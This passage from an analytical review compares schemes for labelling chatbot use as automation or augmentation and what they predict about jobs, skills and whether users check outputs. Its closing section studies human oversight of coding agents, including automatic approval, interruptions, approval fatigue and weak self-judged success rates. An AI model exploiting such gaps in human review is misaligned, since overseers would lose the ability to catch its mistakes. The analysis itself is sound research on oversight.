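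Tomlinson and colleagues scored how well the AI's actions and the users' goals covered each occupation's activities. Media and financial occupations leaned towards the AI's actions, which suggests that people in them are more likely to delegate tasks. Food preparation leaned towards users' goals, which suggests assistance. The researchers warn against concluding that the first group will lose jobs or pay and the second will gain, and they cite the same history of cash machines and bank tellers that Autor used. Their scheme gives better evidence than Anthropic's about which activities the AI carries out, but it doesn't record who made the choices along the way or who checked the result.

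### Asking, Doing and Expressing

In 2025 Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues introduced a three-way scheme for classifying messages in OpenAI's ChatGPT data. OpenAI (2026) defines Asking messages as requests for facts or guidance that the user can learn from or use in making a decision. Doing messages request that ChatGPT perform a task, and Expressing messages do neither. The classifier labels single messages, using earlier ones as context, so a conversation can contain all three types.

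Doing covers much of what Anthropic calls Task Iteration and counts as augmentation, so it isn't equivalent to automation, despite its name. Someone who asks for a letter and then nine changes to it sends ten Doing messages, but on Claude.ai the same exchange would count as one augmentation conversation. More iteration therefore raises the Doing share and lowers the automation share, so the two companies' figures could move in opposite directions even if their users changed in the same way.

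The figures diverged. On ChatGPT, Asking and Doing were about equal in mid-2024, but by July 2025 Asking had grown to just over half of messages and Doing had declined. On Claude.ai, Directive use rose over the first eight months of 2025. The units of analysis may not fully explain the contrast, since the two products have different users, but it is only weak evidence that either group was becoming more or less willing to delegate.

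Chatterji and colleagues compared their classifier with human labels on messages from WildChat. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), working outside OpenAI, tested a version of the scheme in *How People Use ChatGPT*. They collected 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, labelled each user message with GPT-5-mini, and gave each conversation the most common label among its messages. They then checked 194 conversations against human labels. The F1 score combines how often the classifier is right when it uses a label with how many of the true cases it finds, and a perfect score is 1. It was 0.84 for Asking and 0.77 for Doing. The classifier did much worse on Expressing, and people agreed only 35% of the time when it chose that label.

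Roy Chowdhury and Garimella compared the first three active months of 449 long-term users with their last three. Expressing rose by 13.7 percentage points, while Asking fell by 10.6 and Doing by 3.0. Taken literally, these figures mean that people delegated slightly less as they gained experience. That trend is less certain because one of the researchers read 400 of the conversations labelled Expressing and found that nearly all of them contained a request for information, advice or a task. OpenAI's definition of Expressing would exclude those conversations, but the study used a broader one that includes sharing emotions, statements or reflections. Users may have begun to give more personal background with their requests, which would change how they talk to chatbots but wouldn't show whether they were handing over fewer tasks.

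OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for Doing at work as outside it. This figure compares two settings, although the title suggests a change over time. Delegation is probably heaviest in business accounts and in Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, but the data leave out both, as OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) acknowledges.

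### Measuring the size of the job

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studies Codex use, with the delegated workflow rather than the conversation as the unit of analysis. It describes most of this use as production rather than consultation, and measures how much work people hand over. In one analysis, a classifier estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of sampled individual users who sent at least one request estimated at eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026.

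This measure rises when people send more requests, because each request is another chance to send a long one. But more requests probably don't explain the whole increase. If every user had sent four times as many requests of the same kind, the share would have risen from 2.1% to only about 8%. So people seem to have been delegating larger jobs, provided that the classifier's time estimates are consistent from month to month.

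Johnston and colleagues also counted how many agents each user ran at once, which they could do from the logs without a classifier. In one week of June 2026, 28.6% of OpenAI's own staff ran five or more at once at some point, while 67.4% of users on business accounts never ran more than one at a time. These counts are good evidence of how much execution people delegate, but weaker evidence of how many decisions they delegate, because a user might specify an eight-hour job in twenty pages of requirements or in one sentence.

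OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* uses a cruder measure to support its claim that leading firms are moving "from assistance to delegation". In June 2026, Codex produced 64% of the tokens (fragments of words) that Codex and ChatGPT generated for business customers. This figure measures text rather than people or tasks. Johnston and colleagues found that Codex produced 63.3% of the tokens for users on business accounts, but only 17.3% of those users had used it in the previous 28 days. Nearly 40% of Codex turns used no external tool, so some of the text was probably ordinary conversation. The measure would also rise if agents became wordier, even if nobody delegated more.

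### Several labels for one conversation

Researchers in human–computer interaction have tried giving each interaction several labels. Shao and colleagues were among the outside groups that Anthropic allowed to query its usage data. They used a classifier to label each of 249,834 conversations on 17 questions, including how precisely the user specified the request, who led the work, and what the user did with the output.

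Shao and colleagues used the Human Agency Scale to label who led the work in each conversation. At H1 the AI acts alone, and at H2 it needs minimal human input. H3 is an equal partnership. At H4 the human leads and the AI assists, and at H5 the human has complete control. They treat H1 and H2 as automation and H3 to H5 as augmentation. They put 72% of conversations at H4 and 18.2% at H1 or H2.

If people used Claude much as they did in February, when Anthropic's labels gave 44% automation, then at least 26 of every 100 conversations would count as automation under Anthropic's labels and as augmentation on the Human Agency Scale. Behaviour could have changed a little in that time, but nothing in Anthropic's series suggests a change that large. Most of the difference probably comes from what each scheme treats as human involvement. Anthropic's categories depend heavily on whether the user sends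 further messages. Shao and colleagues describe H4 users as people who direct the AI as a tool and keep ownership of the work. Someone who types a single request could fit that description.

Shao and colleagues also scored the same users on how far they broke tasks into parts. In 41% of conversations, the user got the lowest score, meaning that they requested the whole output at once. The researchers describe the prevailing approach to prompting as "autonomous delegation rather than step-by-step management". This can be consistent with human leadership, because a person can set the goal and still leave all of the execution to the model. But readers who see only the 72% figure will get too strong an impression of people closely managing the AI.

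The results by task are similarly ambiguous. The AI-led share was 58.7% for making presentations and 53.3% for converting document formats, but only 4.9% for personal medical guidance. A person who asks about a medicine still decides whether to take it, but if they do whatever the answer recommends, they have less control over the outcome than someone who glances through a converted file.

For each label, the researchers compared the classifier with their own answers on only ten WildChat conversations. Initial accuracy was 56%, and they rewrote the prompts until it reached 100% on those same conversations. A perfect score on ten new conversations would still be compatible with a true accuracy of about 72%, and a score on conversations used to tune the prompts is weaker evidence. The researchers also tested whether the labels varied enough across 10,000 conversations, but a classifier can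 use every category often and still use them wrongly.

In that test, the researchers expanded three of their scales from five points to six to discourage the model from defaulting to the middle value of 3. The same problem could affect other rating scales. Anthropic's autonomy rating has five points, and its averages for two very different groups of requests, software development and managing everyday life, were both about 3.5. The two groups may really involve similar levels of autonomy, or the classifier may be avoiding the ends of the scale.

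*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (2026) addresses more directly who decides. It uses a language model to split a dialogue into its smallest actions, support each with a quotation, and label each one Shaper, Executor or Other. A Shaper action creates or revises the goal or its requirements, and an Executor action carries them out. Both the user and the model can take either kind of action. For example, an office manager who asks for the budget to be moved to the top of a summary is shaping, and so is a model that proposes a new section on risks.

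Under this scheme, each requirement in the engineer's 800-word specification would count as a separate act of shaping. The weakness of counting actions is that it gives them equal weight, so deciding who the document is for would count no more than deciding its title.

Such labels can also come from interviews. For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), two researchers coded 22 interviews with people who had just used a chatbot called Day. They recorded four aspects of agency (intention, execution, adaptation and delimitation) and whether each belonged to the human, the AI or both. If a participant only acknowledged a suggestion from Day, the researchers coded intention by the AI. If the participant then visited the place Day recommended, they also coded execution by the human. A chat transcript that ended with the suggestion would not show whether the visit happened.

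### Three conversations under seven schemes

Suppose a shop owner has three conversations with a model:

- **Translation:** The owner pastes a product description, asks for it in French and leaves.
- **Website:** The owner asks for a website for the shop, then comes back four times with small changes, such as a larger logo.
- **Supplier:** The owner pastes quotes from two suppliers, asks which is better, reads the recommendation and replies, "Thanks, I'll go with the second one."

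The entries below follow the published definitions, though a classifier might well choose differently in some cells.

| Scheme | Translation | Website | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five categories | Directive (automation) | Task Iteration (augmentation) | Learning (augmentation) |
| AI autonomy rating | Low | High | Medium or high |
| User goal and AI action | Same: translating | Same: building web pages | Different: buying supplies, giving advice |
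| Asking, Doing, Expressing | Doing | Doing, five times | Asking, then Expressing |
| Human Agency Scale | H2, minimal human input | H3 or H4, shared or human-led | H4, human-led |
| Shaper and Executor | Owner shapes, model executes | Both shape, model executes | Both shape, model executes |
| What the user did with the output | Used it directly | Critiqued it | Used it directly |

The schemes' labels are most consistent for the translation, a small job that the model does alone. The autonomy rating also indicates that the job involved few decisions.

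The schemes differ more on the website. Anthropic's counts it as augmentation because the owner kept coming back, but the owner contributed little. The model chose the layout, wrote the text and produced the code, so the autonomy rating is high and the goal and the action match. OpenAI's scheme gives the website and the translation the same label, while Anthropic's labels the website augmentation and the translation automation.

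The supplier conversation probably matters most to the business. The owner adopted the model's choice after one exchange, but most of the schemes make the conversation look safely under human control because the owner asked a question and had the final say. The Shaper label would show the model's influence, and the autonomy rating might too, but Learning, Asking and H4 would not.

The ranking of the conversations by human control also depends on the scheme. The owner was more involved in the website than in the translation under Anthropic's categories, but kept more of the decisions in the translation according to the autonomy rating. Both descriptions are reasonable, so a researcher ranking conversations this way has to specify what kind of control they mean.

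### Who decides, who executes and who checks

If either the person or the model can lead at each step of deciding, executing and checking, there are eight possible combinations, which a binary label has to merge into two groups. This loses information because the same party doesn't usually lead all three steps. API traffic is more automated than chat, yet it leaves the model fewer decisions.

Execution is the easiest of the three to identify. In most chats the model does the writing, whether the conversation is labelled Directive or Task Iteration. Those two labels differ mainly in how often the user comes back, which is a poor measure of who decides, as the engineer's specification and the shop owner's website show.

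The seven schemes almost entirely leave out checking. Of Anthropic's five categories, only Validation is about checking, and there the model checks the user's work. Shao and colleagues' engagement label comes closest to measuring what people do with the output, but it too is based on the transcript, and the researchers note that users may edit the output after the session ends. The shop owner might read French and check the translation line by line, or read no French and publish it at once. The transcript can be identical in both cases, and all seven schemes would then assign the same labels.

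One binary label therefore can't show who decides, who executes and who checks. Separate labels for deciding and executing are practical, since Shao and colleagues applied 17 labels to a quarter of a million conversations, though each label would need much more human validation than theirs had. A label for who checks is less practical because the evidence is often outside the conversation, where a better prompt can't recover it.

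## What the labels predict about jobs, skill and success

A label that leaves out who checks the work would still be useful if it predicted an outcome measured independently, such as employment or a test score. The automation share has once predicted employment fairly well, as occupations where more of the Claude use is automation have lost more of their youngest workers. The augmentation share has predicted much less. For skill, the evidence supports a finer distinction between asking a model to explain something and asking it to produce or repair something.

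### Young workers in automated occupations

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from ADP, which runs payrolls for US employers. It estimated that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations had fallen by 13% relative to others, after allowing for anything that affected whole firms. The paper ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' ratings of which tasks language models could affect, so the 13% figure doesn't depend on Anthropic's labels.

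In a second step, the researchers ranked occupations by the share of related Claude conversations that Anthropic had labelled automation, and then separately by the share labelled augmentation. Among the youngest workers, employment fell in the occupations with the highest automation shares. There was no such pattern for augmentation, and the fifth of occupations with the highest augmentation shares had some of the fastest growth.

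Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) published a revision in August 2026, with data up to that June covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. One regression includes the automation share, the augmentation share and total Claude use together. This is a much better test than sorting occupations into groups, because occupations with high automation shares also use Claude more. The average occupation in the highest automation group accounted for 0.73% of Claude conversations, against 0.05% in the lowest.

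The table shows how many percentage points higher or lower employment growth from November 2022 to June 2026 was in occupations where a share was one standard deviation higher. A standard deviation is a typical amount of variation between occupations.

| Age | Automation, March 2025 labels | Augmentation, March 2025 labels | Automation, later labels | Augmentation, later labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
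| 22–25 | −9.8 | +1.6 | −8.4 | −1.0 |
| 26–30 | −3.6 | +1.0 | −4.1 | −0.2 |
| 31–34 | −1.7 | +1.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| 35–40 | −1.4 | +0.4 | −1.8 | −1.2 |
| 41–49 | −0.8 | +2.4 | −0.8 | +2.4 |
| 50+ | −0.6 | +1.5 | −0.4 | +1.4 |

For the youngest group, the automation estimates are large and several times their margin of uncertainty, while neither augmentation estimate differs clearly from zero. The gap between automation and augmentation is also too large to be explained by chance. Using labels from three later releases barely changes the result, even though Anthropic had by then switched classifiers and added API traffic. Classifier error matters less here than for the headline percentages, because the comparison depends mainly on how occupations rank.

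The augmentation share does predict slightly higher employment among workers over 40. The researchers take the two age patterns together as their most direct evidence that AI replaces what junior workers do and helps experienced ones. But the types of occupation in each group may explain part of this. In the March 2025 data, the most augmented group includes registered nurses and maintenance and repair workers, whose jobs a chatbot mostly can't do however people use it. If those jobs are growing, collaboration with Claude probably has little to do with it. The researchers got similar results after dropping occupations that rarely use Claude, which partly addresses this concern. However, the groups also aren't very stable. Supervisors of office staff, for example, are highly automated in the March 2025 data but highly augmented in the later releases.

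The revision keeps the main finding about young workers but measures it differently. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew about 10% in the less exposed ones, which gives a headline gap of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in the data up to July 2025, so it has widened by four points. Comparing 19% with the original 13% would suggest six points, but the 13% was measured differently. The researchers also replaced "augmentation" with "complementary usage", because labour-augmenting technology has a different, formal meaning in growth economics.

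Other parts of the revision weaken the case that AI caused the gap:

- **Education:** The most exposed occupations employ more graduates. Allowing for this halves the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths, from 18 points to 9.
- **Earlier trends:** Exposed occupations boomed in the pandemic and had been losing ground since mid-2020, over two years before ChatGPT. About 13 of the 30 points they have lost since then only reversed the boom.
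- **Other data:** Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 in a large national survey, where it was indistinguishable from zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services.
- **Comparisons within firms:** With the original filters and the new data, the estimate for the most exposed fifth shrinks from about 12% to 5% and is no longer statistically significant.

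These checks concern Eloundou and colleagues' ratings rather than the labels. The researchers argue that education or interest rates wouldn't explain why losses are concentrated among young workers in automated occupations. The argument is reasonable, but the regression behind it doesn't control for education, the one control that made a large difference elsewhere. An occupation full of routine, documented work could have a high automation share and, for some other reason, fewer openings for graduates. Reduced hiring could also lead to automation, since a team that has stopped hiring juniors may give their tasks to Claude.

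The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) reports the same contrast between the two shares, but it uses the same payroll company's data and the same labels, so it isn't separate confirmation. Its survey of other research includes more useful evidence from Denmark, where Humlum and Vestergaard found the same divergence by age whether or not firms encouraged their staff to use AI. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the divergence to differ at least somewhat between these two groups of firms.

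The automation share predicts where young people's employment has fallen, and it does so better than total usage or the augmentation share. We don't know whether it would still do so after controlling for education, or whether Directive or Feedback Loop conversations account for the result. The type of conversation matters because Feedback Loop conversations are nearly all about code, so a high automation share may partly reflect which jobs involve programming.

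### An exposure measure that favours automation

In March 2026 Anthropic built the distinction into a measure of how vulnerable each occupation is, called observed exposure. A task counts as covered if a language model could in theory speed it up and Claude users do it often enough at work. Automated use then gets full weight and augmented use gets half. In simplified form:

task weight = automated share + 0.5 × augmented share

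observed exposure = the sum, over covered tasks, of (share of working time × task weight)

Computer programmers have the highest score, 75%. Since no task can have a weight above 1, covered tasks must take up at least 75% of a programmer's time. If all of that use had been augmentation, the score would be half the covered time, or between 37.5% and 50%. Programmers would then rank below data entry keyers, who score 67%. The weighting can therefore change which occupations look most at risk.

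If covered tasks take up 90% of programmers' time, their score implies that about two thirds of their AI use is automated. A classifier that found four points less automation would then lower the score by only 1.8 points. If Feedback Loop made up 20 points of programmers' use, counting it as augmentation would lower the score by 9 points to 66%, just below that of data entry keyers.

Anthropic compared the measure with official US projections of job growth from 2024 to 2034. For every 10 points of observed exposure, projected growth was 0.6 points lower, while Eloundou and colleagues' ratings alone showed no such relationship. The difference is small, about 4.5 points over the decade between programmers and an occupation with no exposure. It also can't be attributed to the labels, because observed exposure differs from the older ratings in several ways, including whether anyone uses Claude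 for the task at all. Comparing the measure with a version that gave automation and augmentation equal weight would show what the distinction adds. The projections are also only forecasts, and Anthropic notes in the same report that past ones added little to simply extending existing trends.

The comparison with real outcomes found that unemployment among the most exposed quarter of workers has not risen measurably since ChatGPT's release relative to workers with no exposure, though it could have missed a difference of less than about one percentage point. Among people aged 22 to 25, the rate of starting jobs in the exposed occupations fell by 14%, which was barely statistically significant. That agrees with the payroll data about who is affected. But both comparisons are between workers such as programmers and financial analysts and workers such as cooks and lifeguards, whose work hardly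 appears in Claude's logs. They therefore test whether AI use matters, but not whether it matters if that use is automation or augmentation.

### Experience and success

The case for augmentation as a sign of skilled use comes mostly from Anthropic's data on how long people have had accounts. In its March report, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier, who delegate less and iterate more, also had a conversation success rate about 5 percentage points higher.

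Experienced users might bring easier or better-suited tasks, so Anthropic compared new and experienced users within the same narrow kind of request, such as corporate financial analysis. The gap shrank to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the country and whether the use was for work, the gap was about 4 points. The choice of task therefore explains at most part of the gap.

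The regression relates success to the age of the account, not to the interaction label, so it doesn't show that iterating makes people more successful. The label is also unlikely to explain much of the 5-point gap in success between experienced and newer users. Directive conversations were about 8.7 percentage points rarer among experienced users. For that alone to produce the gap, other conversations would have to succeed over 57 points more often than Directive ones (5 divided by 0.087). There may be a real difference, but one that large is unlikely. Experienced users may just write clearer requests, whether they delegate or not.

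Long-time users may also differ from newer ones in ways unrelated to practice, since early adopters aren't typical users and people who gave up on Claude are missing from the data. Following the same people from their first week, including those who later quit, would help with both problems.

Claude also judges success from the transcript, so this isn't an independent test. A conversation in which the user believes a wrong answer and leaves content could easily be rated a success. Iteration might also affect the rating directly, since a user who comes back several times has more chances to say that the result is now right. If so, part of any link between iteration and success would come from those comments rather than from better work.

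### Optimism among heavy automators

People who delegate look quite different in the survey in Anthropic's June report. Anthropic took a sample of 5 to 20 sessions for each of about 9,700 respondents, calculated the share that was automation, and compared it with the person's expectations for the next year.

People who automated more expected AI to take over more of their tasks, yet they were more optimistic about its effect on all six aspects of work in the survey: pay, job security, the ability to find a new job, meaning, autonomy and human contact. The association was strongest for pay and for finding a new job. It hardly changed when Anthropic controlled for how long people had used Claude, a rough proxy for enthusiasm.

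This seems to conflict with the payroll data, in which automation is associated with fewer jobs for young workers. However, the payroll study compares occupations, while the survey compares individuals. An accountant who hands routine work to AI may well benefit even as the firm hires fewer trainees. The survey gives some support to this explanation, since respondents were more worried about their junior colleagues' jobs than about their own, and early-career workers were the most worried about losing work.

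Optimism also doesn't show what later happens to people's jobs or pay. People who like AI may both delegate more to it and expect more from it, and how long someone has had an account is a weak measure of how much they like it. The respondents were unusual too, with 30% working in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US workers, and women making up only 12% of the linked sample. Anthropic could learn much more by asking the same people in a year whether their pay has risen and whether they still have their jobs.

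Of the respondents, 68% said they learned more with AI, and the figure was about the same for heavy and light automators. Overall, 57% felt that AI had made their skills more valuable, and this share rose with automation. Across 20 sessions, someone who automates half the time could easily show an automation share anywhere from 30% to 70%, and noise like that tends to hide real relationships. But the relationship between automation and the perceived value of skills was still visible, so noise probably isn't the whole reason that reported learning barely varied with automation.

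The more serious problem is that people were judging their own learning. Someone who watches Claude write a good contract may feel better informed without being better able to write one. Anthropic grants that the answers don't rule out a loss of skill, which can only be checked by testing people without the AI.

### Learning a new programming library

Shen and Tamkin ran such a test in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library for writing Python programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, and a randomly chosen half could use a chat assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

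The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The paper gives this as 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is nearer 15%. The difference was large (0.74 standard deviations, p = 0.01) and widest on questions about finding errors in code. People with AI weren't significantly faster on average, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 people who had access to AI into six patterns. The last column shows the most plausible labels under Anthropic's original definitions.

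| Pattern | People | What they did | Quiz score | Plausible label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | 2 | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 86% | Learning or Directive |
| Hybrid code and explanation | 3 | Asked for code and an explanation together | 68% | Learning or Directive |
| Conceptual inquiry | 7 | Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 65% | Learning |
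| Delegation | 4 | Had the AI write everything | 39% | Directive |
| Progressive reliance | 4 | Began with a question or two, then delegated | 35% | Directive |
| Iterative debugging | 4 | Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 24% | Feedback Loop or Validation |

People in the first three patterns averaged about 69% on the quiz, roughly the same as the group without AI, while people in the other three averaged 33%. If a classifier labelled the first three patterns Learning and gave the rest an automation label, the split between augmentation and automation would exactly separate the higher-scoring patterns from the lower-scoring ones, with a gap of 37 points.

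But that result depends on how the doubtful cases are labelled. A request for code with an explanation resembles the geometry problem with its steps, which Anthropic's classifier often treated as delegation, so the first two patterns could count as Directive. Shen and Tamkin say that generation followed by comprehension looks nearly the same as delegation. People in the debugging group also asked the AI to confirm that their code was right, which is Validation and therefore augmentation. With those labels, the automation group would average 52% and the augmentation group 50%, so augmentation's huge advantage would disappear even though no one's score had changed.

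The finer patterns therefore predicted the outcomes, and the binary label would have done so only if it happened to match them. The clearest example is the people who used the AI for debugging. They sent between 5 and 15 messages each, more than the delegators, but took the longest and learned the least. Being more involved in the conversation didn't help them, because they had the AI solve the problems instead of working out what had gone wrong.

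The experiment also provides no evidence about most of what Anthropic calls augmentation. None of the six patterns is clearly Task Iteration, and the patterns that went with good scores resembled only the Learning category, and only partly. People in the conceptual group fixed their own errors, which Shen and Tamkin could see in the recordings but a chat transcript would leave out.

The evidence for the patterns is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect. The experiment randomly assigned access to AI, but people chose how to use it, and stronger programmers may prefer conceptual questions. The groups contain between two and seven people, and the quiz came straight after the tasks. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a field study of how competitive programmers practise, cites the experiment as causal evidence and adds that the lowest scores were among those who delegated. But the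 experiment shows that access to AI lowered scores, not that delegating did, and the debuggers had the lowest scores.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews several larger studies that find a similar divide. In one with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later scores on work done without it, and the gains were concentrated among those who had it explain concepts. Those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. In trials with 1,222 people, the harm from using AI was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. The people in these studies also chose how to use the AI, but the agreement between studies makes it more likely that the way they used it had a real effect.

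The strongest causal evidence comes from a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students, which Fan describes. Bastani and colleagues randomly gave some students an ordinary GPT-4 tutor and others a version that offered hints instead of solutions. Compared with students who had no tutor, those with the ordinary tutor scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. The version with hints raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores.

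Fan calls interaction labels "at best noisy correlates" of how much of the thinking people do themselves, and this trial suggests one reason. Two students could type the same request and get a full solution from one tutor but a hint from the other. Anthropic's prompt tells the classifier to focus on how the person structures their requests, so both conversations could get the same label. Yet only one of the tutors left students worse off in the exam.

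## Whether users review what the model gives them

Handa and colleagues suggested that the true augmentation share might be higher than the 57% they reported, because users may edit Claude's answers outside the chat window. They noted that they couldn't observe whether users paste code into their own programs, work suggestions into a document, check answers against other sources, or use them only for inspiration. A user could make a one-line request that is labelled Directive, then spend an hour working carefully with the answer outside the chat, and the logs wouldn't show it.

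Their inference is sound if augmentation means any human contribution to the result, since whatever people do after the chat can only add to that contribution. But it doesn't hold for review, which the label doesn't measure even inside the chat. A fundraiser can spend ten turns asking for a warmer opening and shorter sentences in a letter, and never check whether the charity really helped 4,000 families last year. The classifier would probably still choose Task Iteration. The fundraiser might then edit the letter for another hour in a word processor and still only work on the wording. So as a measure of review, the published share of augmentation could be too high as well as too low.

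Each label can go with review or without it.

| Label | The person reviews the output | The person doesn't review it |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | An office manager asks once for a summary of some minutes, then compares every figure with the minutes before sending it | A shop owner who reads no French asks for a translation and publishes it at once |
| Augmentation | A treasurer revises a grant budget with the model over six turns and recalculates the totals in a spreadsheet | A fundraiser spends ten turns on the tone of a letter and never checks its figures |

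A reader can't reliably distinguish the two columns using a transcript. Even the treasurer's review of the spreadsheet would show up in the chat only if the totals were wrong and the treasurer came back to complain.

### Signs of checking in the transcript

Some checking happens in the chat, where a classifier can look for it. For its AI Fluency Index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude screen 9,830 multi-turn Claude.ai conversations from one week in January for 11 behaviours. Three of these are close to review: checking facts, questioning the model's reasoning, and noticing that it lacks context.

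In 85.7% of the conversations, users iterated, building on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one. Users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in these conversations as in the others, and 4 times as likely to point out missing context. This is the best evidence from transcripts that augmentation and review occur together.

The link is probably weaker than those ratios suggest, because Anthropic recorded only whether a behaviour appeared at least once, and longer conversations give it more chances to appear. Suppose users question the model in 3% of their messages in every kind of conversation. A conversation with two user messages then has a 6% chance of including a question, and one with ten has a 26% chance. The longer conversation is more than four times as likely to include a question, even though its user is no more careful. Iteration also didn't guarantee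 much checking. Conversations with iteration included an average of 2.67 of the ten other behaviours, compared with 1.33 for the rest.

The pattern changes when Claude produces an artifact, Anthropic's term for an output such as an app, a document or a piece of code. The table compares the 1,209 conversations with artifacts to the 8,621 without.

| Behaviour | Difference with an artifact (percentage points) |
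|---|---|
| Clarifying the goal | +14.7 |
| Specifying a format | +14.5 |
| Giving examples | +13.4 |
| Iterating | +9.7 |
| Questioning the model's reasoning | −3.1 |
| Checking facts | −3.7 |
| Noticing missing context | −5.2 |

Users directed and iterated on the work more, but showed fewer signs of checking it. Anthropic's five-category classifier would probably label more of these conversations as augmentation because of the extra iteration, even though they contain less visible review. The declines in signs of checking are unlikely to be due to chance, because the 95% margin of error on each difference is at most about 3.0 points with samples of this size.

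Anthropic suggests several explanations. People may trust work that looks finished. Facts may matter less in these tasks, as when someone is designing a web page. Or users may check the artifact elsewhere, by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The third explanation is plausible for an app, since anyone who opens it will see whether it works, but less so for a document, which can't be run. If a comparison showed that visible checking fell just as much for documents as for apps, testing the product couldn't be the main reason.

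The index can't measure how much people review the model's output overall. It covers only 11 of the 24 behaviours in the framework that Anthropic used, because the other 13, which Anthropic says are arguably among the most consequential, happen outside the chat. The sample also excludes single-exchange conversations, and many Directive conversations would be among those. Asking Claude to explain its reasoning is a fairly weak check, since a model that made a mistake may also produce a convincing justification for it.

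Checking is also hard to track over time in transcripts, because users who find a mistake often come back, while users who find an answer correct usually have no reason to say so. As models make fewer mistakes, transcripts will therefore contain fewer signs of checking, even if people check as much as before. A fall in visible checking could mean that people have stopped reading the answers, or that they read everything and find less to correct.

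### Approving and interrupting agents

Agents leave a more direct record of some human decisions. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can switch on automatic approval, and they can interrupt the agent while it works. The software logs these actions, so researchers don't have to infer them from what people typed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions used it in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between Claude starting and stopping.

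Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people oversee the agent. On this view, beginners approve each step and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder, a technology news site, was less impressed by the same figures, writing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

The four-point rise in interruptions can't be compared directly with the rise of over 20 points in automatic approval, because interruptions are counted per turn and automatic approval per session. In a session of ten turns, a 5% chance of interruption per turn gives a 40% chance of at least one interruption, and a 9% chance gives 61%, an increase of 21 points.

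It is harder to establish whether the interruptions make up for the missing approvals. Anthropic shows that interruptions and automatic approval both rise with experience, but they may not rise in the same sessions. In the extreme case, experienced users might never interrupt the 40% of sessions with automatic approval. If sessions had similar numbers of turns, these users would then have to interrupt 15% of turns in the other 60% to reach the overall 9%. That is unlikely, but so is an even spread of interruptions across all sessions. The interruption rate within automatically approved sessions would be much more informative than the overall rate.

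Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. Claude sorted 500,000 of them by cause, and 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, 7% when the user had received enough help, and 7% when the user wanted to take the next step themselves. If the mix is the same at every level of experience, interruptions to add context or correct something rise with experience from about 1.6% of turns to about 2.9%. The rest of the oversight, if there is any, consists of watching without intervening, and the log doesn't show whether anyone is watching. This matters most for the longest turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but between October 2025 and January 2026 the length exceeded by only one turn in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45.

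Claude also stops on its own to ask questions, and in complex tasks it does so more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic counts these pauses as a form of oversight. They give the user a chance to redirect the work, but the model chooses when that happens. A user who looks at the work only when Claude asks a question will miss any mistake that doesn't prompt Claude to ask.

The dispute also depends on how much review the approvals involved. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly click "approve" stop paying close attention. Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, cites an approval rate of 93%. If users gave most of those approvals without paying attention, a user who switches off the prompts gives up very little review.

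A high approval rate isn't evidence of inattention. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful. A careful user refuses 45 of the harmful requests and mistakenly refuses 25 harmless ones, so approves 93% overall. Another user refuses 70 requests at random and also approves 93%, but refuses only three or four of the harmful ones. Researchers could tell these users apart by planting requests they know to be harmful and counting how many each user refuses.

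Experience may not explain the change in people's behaviour. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more human input, and that manual approval is the default, so beginners may not have changed their settings. It also points out that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before they release it. A lawyer who receives a long contract from an agent has no equivalent test, and may need almost as much expertise to check the contract as to write it.

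Among Anthropic staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* summarises an earlier internal study, in which human turns per task fell from 6.2 to 4.1 between February and August of that year. The two series can't be joined because they give different values for August. Both are consistent with people having less to correct. In the later series, however, Claude also judged whether the sessions succeeded, so a mistake that neither the staff nor Claude noticed would count as an improvement.

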